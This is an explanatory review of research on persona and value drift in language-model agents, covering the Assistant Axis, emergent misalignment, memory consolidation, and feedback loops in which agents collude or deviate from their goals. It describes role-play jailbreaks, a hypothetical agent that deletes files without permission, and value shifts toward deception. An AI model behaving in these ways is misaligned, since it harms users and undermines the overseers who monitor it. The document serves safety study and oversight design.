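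Reviewers, analysts and consultants lie near the assistant's end of the axis, and bards, hermits and ghosts lie near the other end. The team also looked for the direction along which the characters differed most, without using the assistant to define it, and found that it nearly matched the axis. The characters' positions along this direction correlated at more than 0.92 between any two of the three models.

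Pushing the models slightly away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt other personas. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Adding the assistant direction to two models that had only been through pretraining made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. The assistant persona therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the models learned during pretraining.

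The team ran conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user, to see what moves a model away from its usual assistant character. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to that character. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and accusations that it was hiding behind its training. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the models in character.

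Models are more likely to do harm when they move away from the assistant character, although the relation is loose. The team had a model play one of the 275 characters and then asked it a harmful question. The position of the model's first answer on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52, or roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A developer who watches only this axis could see that the file agent had left its usual character but not which character had replaced it.

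Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold models in place, which they call activation capping. At chosen layers, they replace the activations with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v and brings it back to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to jailbreaks based on role-play by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

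A cap depends on the language researchers set it in. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the other languages' axes ranged in similarity to the English axis from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English runs scored 0.969 with each other. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the English cap, so applying that cap would have altered the assistant even when it hadn't drifted.

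### Are personas attractors?

To show that a persona is an attractor, researchers would have to push a model slightly out of character, stop pushing and see it return. To show that a model is bistable, they would also have to show that the same messages leave it in different personas depending on which persona it started in.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the best evidence that personas exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. A small set of directions captured most of these differences, and the sets found using answers from four unrelated fields largely overlapped.

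Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than a change of character. All the results come from one model that had already been through assistant training, so it is unclear whether the directions date from pretraining.

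Different kinds of bad data also seem to change models in similar ways. Nadaf found that models trained separately on bad advice had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for the comparison. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice. In all four, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and jailbroken characters grew stronger, while features linked to refusal and to being an assistant grew weaker. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding of a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

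This kind of convergence shows that training pushes models the same way, but not that they would stay where it puts them or return if something moved them. Another of Nadaf's results comes closer to showing that. Three attempts to remove the misaligned tendency by editing a finished model's weights failed, and in the clearest test about 97% of the internal pattern formed again inside the directions Nadaf had cleared. But the pattern could also have formed again because the edit missed its source.

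Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a more famous case. When two copies of Claude talked to each other without a task, their conversations regularly turned from philosophy to gratitude and then to spiritual themes, sometimes ending in strings of emojis or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests in which the model had a particular task or role. This repeated convergence from different starting points is consistent with an attractor. But in the conversations between copies, each copy was responding to the other, so the attractor may be a property of the pair rather than of a single model.

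That difference matters because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the user's latest message. For each model, they converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next answer. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model that mostly follows the latest message has little tendency to stay in a persona. Two such models talking to each other could still move far from the assistant persona, because each one's messages shift the other.

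The regression isn't a direct test of memory, because the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. In one case study, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen moved far from its assistant persona and gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen gradually returned to the assistant's usual range, and afterwards it refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs. Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor", but the ordinary questions may have caused the return. The case still counts against the idea that a villain persona is permanent once it appears.

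Steering experiments show little sign of a boundary between two stable states. When Yoo and colleagues gave Qwen harmful requests with a role-play jailbreak, it provided useful help 51% of the time. Steering it towards the assistant persona reduced this to 23%, and steering it away raised it to 58%. A gradual response could explain these changes as easily as a sudden jump. In Nadaf's experiment, misalignment also grew with the amount of the persona direction added. Neither result rules out a threshold on individual questions, where the model can still switch abruptly between complying and refusing.

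Nadaf also measured how performance changed as the model's weights moved along the persona directions. A measure of lost performance rose with the square of the distance, about seven times as steeply as along comparable random directions. There was no flat path along which the model could shift into another character without losing performance. However, the measurement covers only the area near the original weights, and another region of good performance could lie further out.

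A model may also have more than one alternative persona. Vetter and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 9B that each produced a different kind of misalignment on the same prompt: grandiose demands for worship, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The features that fine-tuning changed most weren't those with the strongest effect on behaviour, so the size of an internal change would be a poor guide to which features to monitor.

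On present evidence, "attractor" is a loose description of personas. Models have recognisable characters that different kinds of training can reach, but researchers haven't established that an ordinary chatbot stays in character when the conversation no longer supports it. They could test this by putting copies of a model into different characters, giving them the same long series of neutral messages, and measuring whether their positions converge. Convergence would suggest one stable persona under those messages, and lasting separation would suggest several.

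### The rival account: persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning on harmful data might damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than making it adopt a worse character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

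After fine-tuning on insecure code, the characters became cruder. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also contradicted themselves more. Out of 3,000 combinations of character and question, GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart in none before fine-tuning, two after training on secure code and 109 after training on insecure code. Yet the models trained on insecure code showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

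When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly every moral concern. This is hard to explain if the training simply made them adopt one of those toxic characters, though they might have adopted some other character that answers this way.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, the characters varied along 10.5% fewer effective directions after insecure training, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all layers, the gap was only half a percentage point, and each kind of training was run only once. Secure training also caused much of the loss of consistency. Consistency fell by 60% on average after secure training, compared with 75% after insecure training.

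Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different warning signs. If training is selecting another character, the model's activations should move towards that character. If the characters are breaking down, the model should start to contradict itself when testers repeat a question. Costa and Vicente compared finished models and did not establish whether this inconsistency appears before misbehaviour.

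A result from Vetter and colleagues supports part of the selection account. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. One explanation is that a harmful answer to a user is much stronger evidence of the assistant's character than a story about a villain. The difference could also come from the phrasing of AI-written text.

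### Drift in long coding sessions

The Assistant Axis conversations lasted at most 15 turns, but coding agents can work for hours. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions from users of Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied the context at several points in a session and added a question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. Using copies kept the questions from affecting the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

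An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (typical of an assistant). A model might say it has no preferences after filler text, but enthusiastically recommend Python after hours of real work. Of 23 models tested on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after filler text. The drop varied greatly between models. In a later extension of the study, it was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

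Drift usually appeared early and didn't build up. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Across all 57 sessions, the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Coding tools periodically compress a long session into a summary, but this didn't reset the effect, and the average change across 169 compressions was 0.03 points. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, caused a similar shift. The models therefore seem to respond to the presence of real work, not to a gradual change over its course.

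It is unclear how serious the effect is. The average drop for Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and judges from different companies disagreed about whether there was a drop. Simple counts of hedging phrases and other features of the text did confirm a change in style. Some models also became worse at following an instruction to output a single command, or wrote much longer answers. But naming a favourite language is much less serious than deleting files without permission, and the models still said that they were AI systems. Ding and colleagues also found that steering along one internal axis didn't reproduce the change in scores. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis.

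A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to typical assistant answers. Repeating the original instructions worked as well, so the reminder probably acted as a general reset.

### Switches in a conversation and changes to the weights

The drift in these conversations and coding sessions did not alter any model's weights, so a new conversation starts again from the usual assistant unless the system has stored something in memory. Fine-tuning changes the starting point of every later conversation, and only this kind of change is value drift.

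Changes caused by a conversation and changes caused by training are easy to confuse because both can move activations along the same directions, as the persona-vectors study found. A developer who measured the file agent in the middle of a difficult job couldn't tell whether the job or the latest update had changed it. To separate the two, the developer could ask every checkpoint the same questions in a fresh conversation with an empty memory. A change in the answers, or in the activations behind them, would then come from the weights.

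A slow change in the starting point could also make switches within conversations more common. Suppose the file agent starts 10 units from the point at which it stops acting like an assistant. Suppose also that stressful conversations push it towards that point by 4 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2. About 0.1% of those conversations would push it past the point. If updates move the starting point to 8 units away, the share rises to 2.3%. It reaches 16% at 6 units and 50% at 4 units.

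Yoo and colleagues suggest something similar for languages with less training data, where the model's usual state is already closer to role-play and a smaller push might be enough. Short tests of the file agent on tidy folders might show nothing unusual throughout the change. Its developer would be more likely to notice the problem by replaying the same long, stressful conversations with each new checkpoint.

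## Reflection and memory consolidation that change an agent's values in one step

An agent with fixed weights can still change suddenly if memory consolidation turns its stored records into a general rule. The records may build up slowly and harmlessly, each affecting only an occasional decision, but the rule can affect every decision as soon as the agent stores it.

### How twenty notes become one rule

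Most agents with a memory first write records of what happened, such as a request, an action and the user's reply. When a new task arrives, software searches these records and copies the best matches into the prompt. Some agents also condense what they have stored. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) describe several methods for this in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. In Reflexion, an agent explains to itself why a solution was wrong and stores the explanation. Agent Workflow Memory turns records of completed tasks into reusable procedures.

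Suppose the file agent has stored twenty notes over two months. Each gives a date, a batch of duplicate photos and the owner's reply that the agent could go ahead without asking. Consolidation might then go like this:

1. The agent groups the notes because they all concern confirmation.
2. It keeps what they have in common, which is that the owner waived confirmation, and drops the dates, folders and file types.
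3. It rewrites this pattern as a fact about the owner: "This user does not want confirmation."
4. Software loads that sentence into the prompt for every job and deletes the twenty notes.

Each step looks like ordinary tidying. Together they turn a habit about duplicate photos into a policy on all files.

To put invented numbers on this, let the margin in favour of asking start at 4, and let each retrieved note lower it by 0.3. If the software retrieves at most five notes, the margin for duplicate photos never falls below 2.5, however many notes the agent collects. A job involving tax records retrieves none of them. The general rule, in contrast, lowers every margin by 6. At a temperature of 1, the agent deletes without asking at these rates:

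| Job | No notes | Twenty notes | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate photos | 1.8% | 7.6% | 88% |
| Tax records | 1.8% | 1.8% | 88% |

Someone watching the agent handle tax records would have seen no change until the night of the consolidation. The rule is a factor in all the margins, so it pushes them past zero together.

The rule also goes further than the notes justify. The twenty jobs all involved duplicate photos, so they were not a random sample of deletions. Even if they had been, twenty waivers in a row would be compatible with an owner who wants to be asked before roughly 14% of deletions (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After the software deletes the notes, nobody who reads the rule can see how limited the evidence was.

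The same loss of detail can happen over several rounds if each summary starts from the last one instead of the original records. "Waives confirmation for duplicate photos" might become "usually waives confirmation for duplicates" and then "does not want confirmation". Lam and colleagues call this semantic drift. They point out that an error in a fixed database affects one retrieval at a time, while errors in a store that the agent keeps rewriting persist and accumulate. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't establish how often this happens.

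An agent can also keep following a rule after the facts behind it have changed. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the prompt contained every fact the model needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges found that it had relied on outdated or incomplete information in 16 of those failures. Human annotators tended to identify this cause less often, so 16 is probably an upper estimate. If the file agent's owner later asks it to check before deleting invoices, the agent may store that request and still follow the older rule.

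### Value systematization

The rule about confirmation concerns one user, but an agent might condense its own priorities in a similar way. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes an agent that comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. The main human example is utilitarianism. A person starts with ordinary views about honesty, fairness and kindness, then comes to care mainly about maximising welfare and treats the rest as ways to achieve it. The process involves a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism.

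More than one principle can fit the same past behaviour. Suppose the file agent has separate priorities about asking first, keeping backups, reporting mistakes and saving the owner's time. "Do what the owner would approve of" and "spare the owner effort" might both fit nearly everything it has done so far, but they lead to different decisions about whether to delete the only copy of the accounts without asking.

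An agent could slowly accumulate special rules and then suddenly replace them with a general principle. Suppose each rule carries a penalty of 1 for complexity, while the principle carries a penalty of 5 for complexity and another 10 for overturning some existing judgements. The totals are equal at fifteen rules, so the principle becomes the better option when the agent adds a sixteenth. This calculation is only an illustration; Ngo gives no such formula and says that researchers still need good ways to measure simplicity and conservatism inside a network.

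The result can be good or bad. In Ngo's examples, an AI system that values obedience and human morality might come to value whatever people would want in some idealised setting. One that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over them. Ngo thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect, partly because behaviour may stay the same at first. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might come to value it only as a means to welfare, and nobody would notice until that person thought a lie would improve welfare.

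Ngo doesn't claim that the change has to be abrupt, and says the resulting move towards deception may be "a fairly continuous process". Training may also push in the other direction, because a system rewarded for only one narrow form of a broad value may keep that form and lose the rest. Ngo accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

The main objection in the comments is that an agent has no reason to make the switch. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and W is a useful summary of them, it can use W for quick decisions and keep checking that W still serves X, Y and Z. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague for this. For example, rules against lying and causing harm don't settle what to do when they conflict. Adopting a broader principle resolves the conflict but changes what the rules mean. Another commenter notes that an agent could instead add an exception for each conflict,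 as chess players refine their rules with experience. An agent that did this would change its values case by case.

### Would agents reflect on their goals?

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that agents which keep learning are likely to reason their way into changes like these. They call this reflective goal-formation. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, starts from the usefulness of questioning one's goals. An agent that plans well has to ask whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it could ask the same about its main goals.

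The post lists several things that might prompt it to do so, including a conflict between its goals and encouragement from developers. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic says it hopes the model will reflect on its core values and find that it endorses them. An agent may also face an unfamiliar situation in which people have no settled preferences, so it has to work out what they would want.

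A shift in an agent's basic concepts could have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An agent that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, doesn't exist. It could keep valuing the ordinary idea, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters. In a more ordinary case, the file agent might learn that two identical contracts in different folders can serve different legal purposes, which would change its idea of a duplicate and therefore which files it is willing to delete.

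Until recently, a model lost its conclusions from a chat when the chat ended. An agent with memory can save a conclusion and start from it next time, and if many copies share the memory, they all start from that conclusion. This is the best-supported part of the argument, since products with such memories already exist.

Whether agents will question their main goals at all is more contested, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view. An agent can think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. Thorough character training might also give it values that survive reflection. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one discussion participant thinks that a highly capable system must be able to pursue goals, but that its goals could differ between contexts. The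 other thinks such goals would be unstable once the system reflected on them. Neither Ngo's post nor the 2026 series reports an experiment in which reflection changed an agent's values.

### What the memory experiments measured

Experiments have tested parts of this process, mostly the influence of stored text on later choices. Dabas and colleagues used their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, to show that memories of a user's private habits can worsen the settings an agent chooses for unrelated work. They also tested the storage step. A simulated user mentioned each habit over three turns of ordinary conversation, and three memory programs decided what to keep and retrieve. In one conversation, the user described eating very fast, then asked for short answers to casual questions. The programs often dropped such context and stored the preference as a general instruction.

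With these stored preferences, GPT-5.4 chose a worse value for 35% to 41% of the critical settings and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 70% to 73%, compared with 4% to 11% with neutral memories. So the generalising step in the file agent's example happens in existing software. But generalising didn't make the outcome worse, because the figures were higher, at 50% and 80%, when the researchers put the original memories in the prompt word for word. They had also coached the simulated user to describe habits as recurring patterns, which are easier to generalise than twenty dated notes.

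A smaller test on 21 scenarios about impatient users comes closer to showing a one-step change. The team kept the number of memories fixed and replaced neutral ones with biased ones, a quarter at a time. Gemini's rate of worse settings jumped from 7% to 88% when a quarter of the memories were biased, and was 89% when all were. GPT-5.4's rate rose steadily to 31%. How suddenly biased memories take effect as they accumulate seems to depend on the model. But the team didn't test any share between zero and a quarter, and it compared ready-made sets of memories rather than following one agent as its memories accumulated.

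The agents seldom gave the user a chance to intervene. In a separate check on the same scenarios, the models could ask a question before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification in 1 of 105 runs, and Kimi K2.5, the most cautious model, did so in 34.

Memory can also alter a model's reasoning while its answer still looks sensible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 422 open-ended questions on topics such as careers, ethics and money. They asked each question with and without a sentence stating a fact about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability, and chose the questions so that these facts were irrelevant. Another model then labelled each step of the written reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal feeling.

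The drift score is the number of mismatched labels in the best alignment of the two sequences, divided by the length of the longer one. If the reasoning goes from "protective, practical, social" to "protective, personal, personal", the score is 2/3. All ten kinds of personal fact raised the scores of all four models above their normal variation. On a related score, the effects ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Meaningless filler in the same position had no significant effect in the two models used to validate the method. The final answers often remained plausible, though human raters found them less helpful.

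This is evidence that memory affects which values a model appeals to, but not that the effect is sudden. The researchers added one sentence to one question at a time, without consolidation or gradual build-up. The result matters most for testing, because a reviewer who compares only the file agent's answers before and after a consolidation could miss a change in its reasons.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) produced a clear one-step change by editing the file in which an agent describes itself. The original text called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the new text called for brief, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1 scored its answers to five risky work tasks, such as deciding whether to deploy an urgent software fix. The edit alone raised the decisiveness score from 2.0 to 7.0, before the agent had stored any memories.

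Tallam then let the agent collect memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and restored the original description. The score fell only to 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam calls this hysteresis, but the test restored only one of the two things that had changed and left the memory in place. Clearing the memory too would have given the model exactly its original input, so the result isn't evidence of two stable states. The memories also came from users who wanted quick answers, so the agent may have been doing what they asked. Still, a developer who restores the file agent's instructions but leaves its notes unchanged may recover much less than expected.

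In a second experiment, the stored memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Measured by difference in meaning, 78% of the shift remained in GPT-4o-mini and 80% in Claude Haiku 4.5 after Tallam restored the original description. But because the memories were irrelevant, these high figures may reflect only the effect of extra text in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from the originals about as much with the original description and irrelevant memories (0.149) as with the edited description and no memories (0.153). Tallam acknowledges that this experiment can't distinguish a shift that persisted from the effect of extra text.

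The wider argument in *Layered Mutability* rests on a proposed framework. Tallam scores how hard each part of an agent is to oversee with the formula

rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

This gives 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for the weights. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations, so the ranking is a hypothesis. Tallam also expects the main danger to come from many reasonable updates that add up to an unauthorised change, rather than from a single abrupt change.

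An agent's past actions can influence it too, even without a summary. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to favour the environment. Newer models followed their instructions almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted from the goal over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next ten steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal.

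In another version, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its instructions to minimising emissions. Nearly every run ended with the agent fully following one goal or the other. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. This all-or-nothing pattern resembles a threshold, and it shows that a record of past conduct can strongly influence some models to keep pursuing an earlier goal. But because the researchers changed the goal abruptly and kept the whole history in the prompt, the experiment doesn't test whether slowly accumulating records, or a summary of them, would suddenly change an agent's goal.

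### Reviewing a rule before it takes effect

When a rule changes behaviour in one step, overseers have no trend to notice, but they do have a definite moment to act. Anthropic's dreaming feature already writes its reorganised memories to a separate store by default. The file agent's developer could run the agent on the same 200 requests with the old store and the new one. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the memories.

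A rule that raised the rate of unapproved deletions to 88% would be obvious after a few requests. A rule that applied to only 2% of requests would be harder to catch. A random sample of 200 requests would have a 98% chance of including at least one that the rule applied to, but one odd answer is easy to dismiss. But because the rule is in plain language, the developer can read it, work out where it would do the most damage, and test those cases.

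Lam and colleagues propose checks at the same point. Before a new entry becomes permanent, software would compare it with established facts and control who may write to the store. Old entries would also lose influence according to

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the entry, and η and κ set how quickly it fades. This would clear out forgotten notes but do little about "This user does not want confirmation". The software retrieves that rule for every job, so t keeps returning to zero.

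Keeping the evidence would help more. Fan and colleagues built a memory system that links each entry to the entries it depends on, flags it for rechecking when any of those entries change, and keeps replaced entries for audit. With such links, a reviewer could open the file agent's rule and see that all twenty notes concerned duplicate photos. On the team's benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.3% of questions correctly with this system, compared with 20.5% with the best rival method.

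Tallam also points out that you can't tell from reading a memory how strongly it will affect later choices. Telling the model to disregard irrelevant memories helps only partly. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, this instruction reduced GPT-5.4's rate of worse settings from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% when the memories were neutral. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, but in 50 harder cases it discarded 39% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

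If a bad rule gets past review, the developer can still delete it. But the agent may have written other notes while following the rule, such as a record that it deleted forty invoices without asking and nobody complained. Restoring the whole store from before the consolidation would remove those notes too, along with anything useful the agent had learned since.

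## Feedback between a system's outputs and what it learns from next

When the file agent stores a note that it deleted forty invoices without asking and that nobody complained, the note makes another unapproved deletion slightly more likely, and that deletion may produce another note. A small outside push on the agent's priorities can grow in this way. How much it grows depends on the feedback gain, which is how much of one round's deviation carries into the next through the system's own outputs.

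### How the gain turns a small push into a large change

Let x be the share of deletions on which the agent should ask but doesn't. In each round, outside influences such as hurried users add an amount d, and the agent carries over g times the previous deviation:

x(next) = g·x + d

The deviation stops changing when x(next) equals x, which gives

x = d / (1 − g)

Suppose d is 0.01, or one percentage point per round. With no feedback, x stays at 1%. It settles at 2% if the gain is 0.5 and at 10% if the gain is 0.9. If the gain is 1 or more, x does not settle. At a gain of 1 it rises by one percentage point every round, and at 1.1 it goes from zero to 98% in 25 rounds.

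Now suppose the gain itself rises slowly, by 0.01 a month, because the agent consults more and more of its own notes. If there are enough rounds in each month for x to keep up, the deviation develops like this:

| Month | Gain | Deletions wrongly made without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 45 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 48 | 0.98 | 50% |
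| 49 | 0.99 | 100% |

The rate rises by 8 points in the first 40 months and by 90 points in the next nine, although the gain rises at the same speed throughout. An overseer who drew a straight line through months 0 and 40 would expect about 12% in month 49. A real loop won't follow the formula all the way, since its gain usually changes as the behaviour spreads, but the rate generally rises slowly at first when the gain is approaching 1.

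Such a loop does give one kind of warning, because it recovers from disturbances more slowly as the gain g approaches 1. A one-off disturbance is multiplied by g each round, so it halves in one round at a gain of 0.5, in about seven at 0.9 and in about 69 at 0.99. This critical slowing down also precedes a fold. In this equation the lag-1 autocorrelation equals g, so an overseer could estimate the gain while x was still low, provided that the gain changed slowly enough to measure.

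Reviewers can also lower the gain without catching every mistake. If they remove a share c of the wrong deletions from the agent's records before the agent learns from those records, the gain falls from g to g(1 − c). A gain of 1.2 drops below 1 if they catch 17% of the mistakes, while a gain of 2 drops below 1 only if they catch more than half.

### Where these loops occur

The most direct loop occurs when an agent reads a record of its own past actions, because it tends to continue them. User ratings create another loop when a change in the model changes who gives the ratings or how they rate. For example, customers who hate unapproved deletions might stop using the file agent, leaving those who rate such deletions more favourably. A similar loop may have produced the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Developers create a third loop when they train a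 model on text that an earlier version wrote. Agents that read one another's work can also copy habits and pass them on.

All these loops can also reinforce good behaviour. A file agent whose notes show that it asked careful questions and got grateful replies will probably keep asking. Each loop amplifies a push in whichever direction it goes, and the gain determines how strongly.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

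Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that agents which learn from experience can go through a "phase transition", after which immediate rewards, rather than training, govern their behaviour. In all the paper's tests, the weights stay fixed and only the history in the agents' prompts changes, so the drift happens through memory.

Their single-agent test uses mathematics problems. The agent can write Python code, which costs 0.7 units, or reason unaided, which costs 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The team trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use code, one by showing it preferred and rejected answers and the other by reinforcement learning. Each agent solved between zero and five easy problems, kept a summary of its choices and rewards, and then faced a hard problem. The team repeated this for 157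 hard problems and recorded how often the agents used code on them:

| Easy problems beforehand | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, preference training | Qwen3-4B, no extra training | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% | 45.2% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 58.6% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 36.9% | 32.5% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 37.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% |
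| 5 | 17.2% | 28.7% | 24.8% | 47.1% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning lost about 16 points after one easy problem, then 9, 6, 5 and 5 with each further one. The decline slowed, much like a loop with a gain below 1 approaching a new level, and was not a phase transition. Han and colleagues write that tool use in the Qwen models fell most between two and three easy problems, but in their figures all three models lost more between one and two.

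The decline in code use lowered the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy on hard problems from 59.2% to 45.2%, below the 50.3% of the model with no extra training. But it's debatable whether the agents abandoned their values. Skipping the code saves 0.5 units of reward and is the right choice on easy problems. On a hard problem worth 5 units, using code is better if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. However, the sample prompt mentions only the reward of 1.2, and for that reward code would have to raise the chance by 42 points. An agent with that prompt may have been following the incentives it knew about. The experiment also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of exposure to easy problems, because each round adds another easy problem to the history whatever the agent chooses.

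In a second test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. If at least t of them did, everyone's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise the colluders lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. When t was 2 or 4, early successes led more agents to join. In one game, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to eight. When t was 6 or 8, early failures led agents to stop colluding, and collusion often fell to nearly zero. Training against collusion lowered the initial collusion rate at t = 4 from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method, but the rate rose again in later rounds.

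The groups did tip one way or the other, but the threshold comes from the rules of the game. In a single round, an agent that only wants the most money should collude only if it expects each of the other seven to do so with a probability above 12.5% when t is 2, 47% when t is 4, 72% when t is 6 and 91% when t is 8. Any group of reasonable profit-seekers could therefore tip either way. The sample prompt also describes collusion as investing in a shared public pool, without suggesting that investing is wrong, and the message after a success reads "Cooperation succeeded!"

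The third test has no built-in threshold. Eight agents on two opposing sides, such as nightclub owners and residents negotiating a noise limit, made proposals over six rounds. The team counted a violation whenever an agent failed to move the number in the direction its side wanted. In the ordinary Qwen model, most of the increase in violations came right after the first round. GPT models kept to their roles at first, and their violations rose faster from about the third round. This is the study's best evidence of late acceleration, although the measure would also count a sensible compromise as a violation. A Qwen model that the team had trained to keep to its role had few violations throughout, so the effects of training can sometimes persist through this kind of experience.

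### Groups that tip without a built-in threshold

Imitation can create a threshold even when nobody writes one into the rules. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of 50 copies of one model, each of which supports opinion A or opinion B. At every step, the researchers showed one agent all the others' opinions and asked which it wanted to support. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A closely followed

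P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

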